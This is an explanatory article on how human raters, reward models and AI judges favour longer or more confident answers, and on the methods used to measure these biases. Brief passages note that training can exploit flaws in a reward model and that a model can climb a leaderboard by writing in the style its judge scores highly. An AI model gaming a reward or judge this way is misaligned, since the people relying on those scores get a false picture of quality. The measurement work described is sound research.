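# Verbosity and assertiveness biases in human raters and AI judges

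## Preference labels, reward models and AI judges

Verbosity bias and assertiveness bias are errors that raters make when they compare answers written by AI models. Verbosity bias means favouring a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing useful. Assertiveness bias means favouring an answer, or overlooking its errors, because its wording is confident. The raters may be people or AI models, which do the same job for much less money. Developers rely on both because most of what users ask a chatbot has no reference answer to check against.

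An invented question shows the two biases side by side. Suppose a user asks in what year the Berlin Wall fell, and a model could reply in any of these ways:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. |
| Padded | The Berlin Wall, the wall that once divided the city of Berlin, fell in 1989, so 1989 is the year in which the wall came down. |
| Assertive | The Berlin Wall definitely fell in 1989. |
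| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. |

All four answers give the same correct year. The padded version gives it twice and adds a fact that anyone asking already knows, so a rater who prefers it to the plain version for its length shows verbosity bias. "Definitely" and "I'm not sure" are epistemic markers, phrases that signal how sure the writer is. Linguists call markers of certainty strengtheners and markers of uncertainty weakeners. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer with neither a plain statement. A marker doesn't change whether an answer is true, and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) bases its tests on that premise. If the assertive answer said 1987 instead of 1989, it would be false, and a rater who accepted it because of the word "definitely" would show assertiveness bias.

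Real answers seldom differ this cleanly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates verbosity with a one-line answer about the benefits of exercise and a long-winded rewrite. The rewrite also mentions thirty minutes of daily jogging and the stress hormone cortisol, which a reader might want to know about. A hedge can also be useful if it shows the reader when to double-check. Telling a bias from a reasonable preference therefore requires separate tests.

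### How people label answers

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. About 40 contractors produced the labels used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors also rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7. Any two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so the label depended on who gave it for more than a quarter of pairs.

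Projects collect preference labels in different formats. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without ties. Some teams instead collect a rating from 1 to 5 for each answer, then pair the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Whatever the format, developers usually train only on which answer was preferred, not on how strongly. Both answers may be wrong, since the chosen one only has to be judged better than the other.

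The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. The running example in Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The rater chose the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether that was because it was longer, more hedged or more up to date.

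Numerical ratings have the same defect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of model answers from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same answers for ten specific errors, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to respond. Across 900 answers, a regression of the quality ratings on the errors gave refusal the largest weight and factual errors much less. Refusals were also far easier to spot, and workers agreed more closely on them (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on factual errors (0.64). Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators look for shortcuts and rely on what they can see at a glance. Length and tone are both visible at a glance. As a result, a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, a hazard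 that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its account of preference data.

### How a reward model turns labels into scores

Human labels are too slow and too expensive to collect for every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which is a model trained on preference labels to give an answer a numerical score. They typically take a language model, remove its last layer, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

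P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction because it depends only on the gap.

To fit the model to the labels, the training program computes the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores for each labelled pair. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

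This procedure carries the raters' preference for length into the reward model. Suppose 100 raters compare the plain and the padded answer about the Berlin Wall, and 60 pick the padded one. The score gap that best fits these labels is the natural logarithm of the odds, 60 to 40, which is about 0.4 in favour of the padded answer. The same thing happens over a whole dataset. In the simplest kind of reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If longer answers win more often and no other feature accounts for their success, length gets a positive weight. The final score doesn't show whether an extra 0.4 came from padding or from a useful fact.

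### How developers prompt an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers written by models. It can work from instructions alone, without labels of its own. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) group the usual instructions by the type of reply required: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers (with or without the option of a tie), or a selection from a longer list.

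One widely used prompt comes from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, and Lambert reprints it in full. It asks the model to act as an impartial judge, explain its comparison briefly, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. The criteria include depth and "level of detail", but the prompt also instructs the model, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." These instructions conflict because detail adds length. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) includes an example verdict on two travel posts about Hawaii, in which the judge praises both and then picks the one that is "more detailed and provides a wider range of experiences". That sentence alone doesn't show whether the judge was following the instruction to consider detail or letting length influence its choice.

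An AI judge can also express its preference as probabilities. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a model which of two answers was better and used the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as the label, such as 0.6 and 0.4. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because an answer's position can also sway a judge.

### How training uses the scores

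In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model trained on human preference labels scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI model supplies the preference labels. Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, in which the AI judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 and the rescaled rating is used as the reward.

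The main attraction of RLAIF is its low cost. Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI label at less than a cent. The cheaper labels need not reduce quality, at least as measured by human approval. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to the starting model 71% of the time and the RLHF model to the starting model 73% of the time, and they split evenly between the RLAIF and RLHF models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Verbosity and assertiveness biases in human raters put the claim that human labels have little bias in doubt. If most people prefer longer answers, collecting more human labels will average out the noise but not remove that bias.

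Training can also enlarge a small bias. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, since otherwise training may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving the answers. The smaller the weight of this penalty, the more a bias can grow. Suppose the gap is 0.4, as above, and a model at first writes the plain and the padded answer equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, the mathematically best outcome is a model that pads 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred the padded answer. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of padding become 1.5 to the tenth power, and the model pads about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the plain answer.

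### Three raters that can disagree

Human raters, reward models and AI judges all produce preferences between answers, and papers often group the last two together. Gu and colleagues list reward models among the roles a judge can play, and Bharadwaj and colleagues call both "preference models". But all three work differently. A person reads both answers with limited time and patience. A reward model scores each answer separately and has no instructions beyond what it learned from its labels. An AI judge usually receives both answers along with written criteria, and its preferences also reflect its earlier training, which for many models included RLHF.

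A finding about one kind of rater may not hold for another. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three commercial models prompted as judges. The reward models differed most from the human majority on vague answers and answers full of jargon, while the prompted judges differed most on length and vagueness.

Expressed confidence is another example. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model phrases such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, phrases expressing certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. People who saw the same kinds of phrases in a trivia game relied on plain and certain ones about equally, nearly 90% of the time, and mostly did not rely on hedged ones. Hedges did worst with both, but only the reward model scored plain phrases much higher than certain ones.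 The comparison is loose because the players were deciding whether to rely on a single answer, not choosing between answers.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias in AI judges varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one family may not work on another.

### Inherited, amplified or different

A judge that shows one of these biases may have inherited it from human feedback, may have amplified a human bias, or may have a different bias from people. Suppose people pick the padded Berlin Wall answer in 60% of comparisons. A judge that also picks it 60% of the time may have inherited their bias, and one that picks it 85% of the time may have amplified it. A judge that mostly picks the plain answer has the opposite bias. These rates alone don't show where a bias came from, because two raters can have the same rate for unrelated reasons.

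Papers differ on whether AI judges get their biases from human raters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inevitably inherit the biases in them. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer even when the human rater had chosen the shorter one. They suggest that general models may have learned this preference from human data that favoured length, but they leave the cause open. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the verbosity bias of AI judges as different from that of human annotators.

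Part of the disagreement is over how to evaluate an AI judge. Saito and colleagues argue that in RLAIF a judge only has to reproduce human choices, so it is irrelevant whether the longer answers really are more helpful. That is a sensible standard for a cheap substitute for human raters, but a judge that copied every human fault would meet it perfectly. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) recognizes that a gap between people and a judge may reflect a bias in the judge, a harmless difference, or a bias in the people.

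What developers should fix depends on where an AI judge's bias comes from. If the judge inherits it from human labels, the labels need attention, but if it arises in the judge, even perfect labels won't remove it. In either case, training can pass the bias on to new models, making their answers longer or more confident. The bias can also distort rankings, because a model can climb a leaderboard by writing in the style its judge scores highly.

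## How to tell a length or confidence bias from a preference for quality

A rater who usually picks the longer answer may be biased, or the longer answers may usually be better. The same doubt applies to confident wording. Suppose a model's confident answers are right 80% of the time and its hedged answers 50% of the time. A rater who knows the subject compares one of each and judges only whether they are right. In 40% of pairs only the confident answer is right, and in 10% only the hedged one is. In the remaining half, both are right or both are wrong, and the rater picks at random. This rater picks the confident answer 65% of the time without any assertiveness bias.

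Longer answers can also be worse. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that verbose answers are often less accurate, and that models tend to be wordier when they are unsure. A useful test therefore has to use answers whose length or confidence is uncorrelated with their quality, or measure quality separately.

### Padded copies

The simplest test is to add worthless words to an answer and ask a rater to compare the padded version with the original. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version, the "repetitive list" test, on three AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the new list before the old one. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the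 longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie when they compared two identical answers.

The test assumes that the added text is worthless, which is a safe assumption for a list that repeats itself. But such repetition is easy to spot, so a judge that passes may still favour subtler padding. No people took the test, so there is no human rate to compare with the 91.3%.

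*Judging the Judges* uses less obvious padding. It pairs 50 answers with expansions about 2.8 times as long that elaborate without adding facts. The right verdict is a tie, so the bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter. Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44) favoured the longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04).

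Alongside these scores, the paper reports a control of 25 pairs, each matching a complete answer against a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The longer answer is better in these pairs, and the five judges chose it 88% to 100% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that the judges recognise completeness. The evidence is weak for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would favour padding and also score 100% on the control. It is stronger for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which did not favour padding but still chose the longer answer when it contained more.

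The result of a padding test also depends on which answer is padded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 questions, each with two answers that reach the verified result, one of which explains it more clearly. The benchmark they started from, CALM, pads only the less clear answer. A judge biased against padding then has one more reason to choose the better answer, so it looks robust. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer instead, all five of the 2026 language models they tested as judges showed a bias. They often switched away from the better answer once it was padded, although they were instructed to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge in the comparison, favored padded answers.

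Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they receive exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occur by chance:

excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change on a plain repeat

If padding an answer changes 12 verdicts in 100 and rerunning the same comparison without padding changes 4, the excess is 8 points. Under this test, the excess counts as a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points.

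It is debatable whether marking down padding is a bias, because a judge choosing between two correct answers may reasonably prefer the more concise one. If padding makes an answer worse, only a preference for the padded copy is clear evidence of bias. Lukassen and colleagues concede that their GPT-4-Turbo rewrites may change more than the intended property, and they collected no human judgments of the rewrites.

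By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the verbosity bias of 21 recent judges on MT-Bench and found a bias below 0.011 in each. It used only one set of instructions and one measure of length difference, and it warns against generalising beyond them. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is free of verbosity bias.

The equivalent test for confidence is to add "definitely" or "I'm not sure" to a plain statement. A rater who can't check the answer may reasonably treat these words as evidence, because people who say they aren't sure are often wrong and the rater doesn't know that the experimenter added the hedge arbitrarily. A preference for the confident version is therefore much stronger evidence of bias when the rater could have checked the answer. Hedges also add length. The plain answer about the Berlin Wall has 6 words and the hedged one has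 12, so a preference for longer answers could hide a dislike of hedging. A third version that adds six neutral words to the plain answer would separate the two effects.

### Human labels as the baseline

Saito and colleagues wanted a test that works on ordinary pairs of answers and doesn't assume that extra length is worthless. They treated the human choice as correct and compared the judge's error rate when people chose the shorter answer with its error rate when people chose the longer one.

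The idea comes from research on fair classification. A lender offers equal opportunity if it approves creditworthy applicants from two groups at the same rate. Demographic parity, a cruder rule, requires equal approval rates for the two groups regardless of creditworthiness. Saito and colleagues reject demographic parity for judging answers because a rater should take length into account, unlike gender or race.

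Number the two answers 0 and 1. Let Y be the one that people chose, Y′ the one that the judge chose, and S the longer one. Equal opportunity then requires

P(Y′ = 0 | S = 0, Y = 0) = P(Y′ = 0 | S = 1, Y = 0)

When people chose answer 0, in other words, the judge should be as likely to agree if answer 0 was the longer one as if it was the shorter. Saito and colleagues extend this condition to cases in which people chose answer 1, and measure departures from it as a difference between error rates:

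gap = P(Y′ = 1 − Y | S = 1 − Y) − P(Y′ = 1 − Y | S = Y)

The first term is how often the judge disagrees with people when people chose the shorter answer, and the second is how often it disagrees when they chose the longer one. A positive gap means the judge favors longer answers more than people do. Saito and colleagues found a positive gap for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

In a hypothetical example of the formula, people pick the longer answer in 120 of 200 pairs, or 60%. Two judges then compare the same answers.

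| | People chose the longer (120 pairs) | People chose the shorter (80 pairs) | Judge picks the longer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Agrees on 108 (0.90) | Agrees on 48 (0.60) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Judge 2 | Agrees on 102 (0.85) | Agrees on 62 (0.775) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.225 − 0.15 = 0.075 |

The gap also equals the difference between the two agreement rates, which for Judge 1 is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Judge 1 favors longer answers considerably more than people do. Judge 2 picks the longer answer exactly as often as people do, but its gap is 0.075 because it disagrees with them 18 times in each direction, and 18 is a larger share of 80 than of 120. With so few pairs, the margin of error on each gap is a little over 0.1, so chance could explain Judge 2's gap but almost certainly not Judge 1's.

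Noisy human labels can also produce a gap, even when neither the judge nor the people have a verbosity bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 140 of 200 pairs, and people pick the worse answer by accident in one pair out of ten, whichever answer is longer. They then choose the shorter answer in 68 pairs, 14 of them by mistake, and the longer answer in 132 pairs, 6 of them by mistake. A judge that is always right disagrees with people only on those mistakes, so its gap is 14/68 − 6/132, or about 0.16. Several human labels per pair would reduce the problem, but the dataset that Saito and colleagues used has only one.

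The gap also counts a difference of two words the same as a difference of two hundred. Saito and colleagues point out that a judge could have a gap near zero and still behave differently when the lengths are far apart. They recommend plotting the judge's agreement with people against the difference in length.

### Why agreement with people can hide a bias

The larger problem with human labels is that people may also be biased. Suppose careful checking shows that the longer answer is better in exactly 100 of the 200 pairs. People picked it in 120, so at least 20 of their choices were wrong. Judge 2 also picked it in 120, so it made at least 20 mistakes too, though not necessarily in the same pairs. These mistakes can't be detected from its gap of 0.075.

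The formula can show a bias even in a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose people erred on exactly 20 pairs, each time by choosing the longer answer when it was worse. A judge that is always right agrees with them on 100 of the 120 pairs in which they chose the longer answer, and on all 80 in which they chose the shorter. Its gap is 0 − 20/120, or about −0.17, which looks like a bias towards short answers. A judge that copied all 20 human mistakes would have a gap of zero and agree with people on every pair.

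A higher agreement rate doesn't rule out a shared bias either. Judge 2 agrees with people on 164 of the 200 pairs and the copying judge on all of them, while the judge that is always right agrees on 180. Bharadwaj and colleagues define the ideal model as one that matches the human majority, so their measures have the same limit. Measures like these show where a judge differs from people, so a bias that both share doesn't show up.

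### Rewriting an answer twice

Another approach is to construct counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ only in length or only in confidence. A language model can write the second version, but it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with these side effects by having the model rewrite the answer twice and comparing the two rewrites.

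They demonstrated the problem with a feature that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with the other kind of letter. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although nobody had asked it to. One of their reviews received these scores from a reward model:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
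|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate, zero, because neither contains typos. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

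For an answer that starts out short, the procedure is to lengthen it, shorten the result, and compute

effect of length = score of the lengthened version − score of the version shortened again

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". One short answer in their samples, which lists the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134 in its original form, 0.174 after lengthening and 0.163 after shortening again. Comparing the lengthened version with the original puts the effect of length at 0.04, while comparing it with the re-shortened version puts the effect at about 0.01. Most of the apparent reward for length in this case came from other changes GPT-4o made while rewriting. An answer that starts out long goes through the same steps in reverse, and the estimated effect is the average over many answers.

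Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average, assuming that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and that they add a fixed amount to the score whatever the answer's length. The first assumption holds for typos, since GPT-4o corrects them either way. It is doubtful when the rewrites change length, because a model asked to lengthen an answer tends to add facts, and one asked to shorten it may remove them. In the example about drives, the second short version mentions that the drives suit compact devices, which the original bullet point did not. The shortening kept that fact, so it appears on both sides of the comparison. If the shortening had removed it, the method would have counted its value as an effect of length.

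Confidence raises the same difficulty, since removing hedges can change the claim. "This drug is safe" asserts more than "this drug is probably safe", and one may be true while the other is false.

For several open reward models, a plain comparison of long and short answers showed a much larger effect of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. Facts added in rewriting would usually inflate the measured effect of length, so this weakness of the method doesn't undermine their conclusion that the effect is small. They tested reward models, so the result may not carry over to AI judges.

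Bharadwaj and colleagues extended the method by giving the same rewritten pairs to people. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, so human and model preference rates can be compared on the same pairs. The comparison has two weaknesses. Their sample of a lengthened answer, about jogging and cortisol, adds information as well as words. People could also declare a tie, which the formula as written counts as not preferring the altered version. An indifferent person would therefore score 0%, while an equally indifferent reward model that always produces some tiny difference in scores would score near 50%.

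### Matching answers for length

Instead of changing an answer, a researcher can compare only answers of similar length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, reached this approach by asking why longer answers win. They split the quality that a judge perceives in an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

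D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which rises as a text becomes less predictable.

Hu and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of information, using GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. When they pasted the same answer three times in a row, tripling its length without adding information, it won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy. When they asked GPT-4 for concise answers, these beat its normal answers 16% of the time, while detailed answers beat the normal ones 66% of the time. They conclude that length helps an answer win mainly because longer answers contain more information.

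That conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. The formula is an assumption, as the paper states. Conditional entropy doesn't distinguish a useful fact from one nobody asked for, so an answer full of irrelevant detail can have a high information mass. Desirability is defined by what the judge accepts, so a judge's taste for confident wording counts as desirability rather than bias.

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, to remove the influence of length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of reference answers. AdapAlpaca has five sets of references, which GPT-4 wrote to lengths of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words, and it compares each answer with the reference in the same length range. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-4's concise and detailed answers won, as judged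 by 25 human raters and by GPT-4.

| Answers tested | References | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Standard | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Concise | Matched for length | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | Standard | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Detailed | Matched for length | 56.0% | 55.4% |

Matching answers by length brought GPT-4's choices closer to people's, but it also changed what people chose. They were almost three times as likely to choose a concise answer when its rival was of similar length. Whatever matching removed had therefore influenced people too, and it may have been useful information. Matching removes a fuller answer's advantage even when that answer deserves to win.

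The length bands are also wide, so the plain and padded answers about the Berlin Wall, both under 200 words, would count as matched. The references also differ in quality. Those of 600–800 words beat the standard references 71% of the time, but longer ones only 67%, so a model that writes long answers may be compared with a weaker reference.

### Checking both raters against verified answers

Researchers can verify the answers to some questions without relying on a rater. Zheng and colleagues used ten such maths questions and presented each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the usual prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on harder questions with known answers. GPT-4o, using one widely used prompt, picked the right answer in only about 57% of its pairs.

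Figures like these measure how often a judge is wrong, not why. To detect a verbosity bias, a researcher has to compare the errors a judge makes when the wrong answer is longer with those it makes when the right answer is longer. The formula of Saito and colleagues does this if the verified answer takes the place of the human choice:

gap = P(picks the wrong answer | the wrong one is longer) − P(picks the wrong answer | the right one is longer)

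This version applies to human raters as well as AI judges. Suppose that in the 200-pair example one answer in each pair is right and the other wrong, and that the longer answer is right in exactly 100 pairs. A rater picks the longer answer L times and is right in *a* of those cases. The rater is wrong in L − *a* of the 100 pairs where the shorter answer is right, and in 100 − *a* of the 100 pairs where the longer answer is right. The difference between the two error rates is (L − 100)/100, whatever the value of *a*.

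People picked the longer answer 120 times, so their gap is 0.20. Judge 2 also has a gap of 0.20, and Judge 1 has 0.40. These gaps reveal the bias that people and Judge 2 share. A raw preference for longer answers can also be good evidence of bias, provided the longer answer is right exactly half the time.

The same design works for confidence. The researcher gives the confident wording to the right answer in half the pairs and to the wrong answer in the other half. The knowledgeable rater from the start of this section, who picked the confident answer 65% of the time, would now pick it 50% of the time. A rater with an assertiveness bias would stay above 50%.

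Most requests to a chatbot have no verified answer, however, and a bias measured on maths questions may be larger or smaller on requests for advice. Correctness is also only one part of quality. Of two right answers, a longer one that shows its working may be more useful. The difficulty of the questions matters too, because a rater who knows the answer doesn't need to rely on length or tone. A test with easy questions can therefore miss a bias that appears when the rater doesn't know the answer. Yet Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could be misled by a wrong answer even to a problem that it solved correctly on its own.

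### Working criteria for "inherited", "amplified" and "different"

Each test can fail in its own way, so a claim about how a human bias relates to a judge's bias needs at least two kinds of evidence, one about the size and direction of each bias and one about its origin. Researchers should measure size and direction in people and in the judge on the same pairs, using a test that doesn't treat either as the standard.

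| Label | Size and direction | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | People have the bias, and the judge has it in the same direction and at about the same strength | The judge's bias shrinks or disappears if its training labels don't contain the human bias |
| Amplified | Both have the bias in the same direction, and the judge's is clearly stronger | As for an inherited bias |
| Different | People don't have the bias, or they lean the other way, or they show it on other kinds of answers | The judge's bias doesn't depend on the human bias in the labels |

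Either column alone can show that a bias is different, but calling it inherited or amplified requires both columns. On the verified version of the 200 pairs, Judge 2 meets the first condition for an inherited bias, and Judge 1 meets the first condition for an amplified one. The origins of both biases remain unknown.

Comparing the strength of a bias in people and in AI judges can mislead if the two express their preferences in different ways. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 60 in 100 people prefer the padded one. A reward model that has learned this perfectly gives the padded answer a slightly higher score each time. If the researcher counts which answer scores higher, the model picks the padded one in 100% of pairs, while a single human rater picks it in 60%. The model seems to have amplified the bias, although the probabilities implied by its scores match people's preferences exactly.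 Majority votes also distort the comparison. The majority of three raters would choose the padded answer in about 65% of pairs, and the majority of a large crowd would choose it in nearly all pairs. The researcher should therefore compare the model's probabilities with the share of human votes for each answer.

Random errors can make a judge look less biased than the people whose choices it copies, even when it has copied their bias in full. If people pick the longer answer 60% of the time, a judge that copies their choices but picks the other answer in a random 18% of pairs would pick the longer one 56% of the time.

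An AI judge may favour padded answers as often as people do without having got that bias from them. People might skim a padded answer and take its length as a sign of effort, while the judge might favour it because its prompt asks for a high "level of detail".

If people and the judge make the same mistakes on the same pairs, that is better evidence that the judge inherited its bias from human labels, but this can also happen without inheritance. Lukassen and colleagues found that, across all the biases they tested, two types of AI judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. They could not tell whether those prompts are hard for any model or whether the rewrites had changed more than they should. An ambiguous question or a flawed rewrite could mislead people and a judge in the same way. To show that a bias came from human labels, a researcher has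 to change the labels and see whether the bias changes too.

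## Measuring how much human raters favour longer answers

Training labels, public votes and experiments on readers all suggest that people favour longer answers, a bias that AI judges could inherit. The effect is tiny in some of these data and large in others, and much of this variation comes from differences in what the studies measured.

### Chosen and rejected answers in training data

The simplest check is to compare the lengths of the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) does this for HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs in which people compared two versions of a conversation with an AI assistant. The chosen texts average about 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. The medians are 739 and 716. In most pairs, the two texts are almost equally long.

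A gap this small between the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers could reflect either a weak or a fairly strong preference for length. Suppose the two answers in each pair always differ by 80 characters and raters choose the longer one 60 times in 100. The chosen answers are then longer by (60 × 80 − 40 × 80) / 100 = 16 characters on average. If the answers always differed by 400 characters, the same gap would mean that raters chose the longer one only 52 times in 100. The share of pairs in which raters choose the longer answer is therefore a better measure of their preference than the gap in average length.

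The character counts may also make the gap look smaller than it is. The paper's sample rows contain whole conversations, which are identical up to the last reply. If the counts include this shared text, the 16-character gap is a larger fraction of the reply than of the 940-character total. Opposite preferences can also cancel out, for instance if people favour long replies to requests for advice and short replies to dangerous requests.

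Oprea and Bâra found that a reward model picked the chosen answer 75% of the time when given each answer's length alongside its text, up from 72% with the text alone. A toxicity score raised accuracy more, to 78%.

Raters can show a length preference only when the answers differ in length. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), one answer is more concise than the other in 79% of pairs in PRISM, 66% in MultiPref (a dataset with expert and non-expert labels) and 47% in a set of votes from a public chatbot arena.

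In PRISM, the source of the earlier question about South Africa's president, up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the user rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Their regression compared answers to the same prompt on twelve text features, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Length had the largest coefficient. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings.

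The effect is modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers to a prompt. The coefficient for length fell to 1.84 in later turns, where both answers came from the same model. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of whether the answers were correct, so raters may have given some of these points for information rather than length.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

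On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the one they prefer. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a single strength, β, rather than scoring each answer.

To keep length and formatting from distorting the ranking, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group behind the site, introduced a correction known as style control, which adds four terms to the formula:

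P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is a difference between the two answers, in length, headers, bold text or lists, and each γ is the weight of that difference in the votes. The difference in length is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

with lengths in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 and answers of 520 and 500 tokens by only 0.02, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then normalises the differences to make the four weights comparable, and estimates all the β and γ values together from the votes. Because each model keeps its own strength, the weight for length depends on how the same models fare when their answers are relatively longer or shorter.

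The fitted weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of the normalised length difference is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that much beats an equally strong model's answer about 56% of the time, since σ(0.249) is 0.56. With length as the only style term, its weight was 0.267. Without the length term, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

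Style control changed the ranking considerably. The table gives the overall rank of five models in August 2024 with no correction, with a correction for length only, for formatting only, and for both.

| Model | No control | Length | Formatting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
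| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

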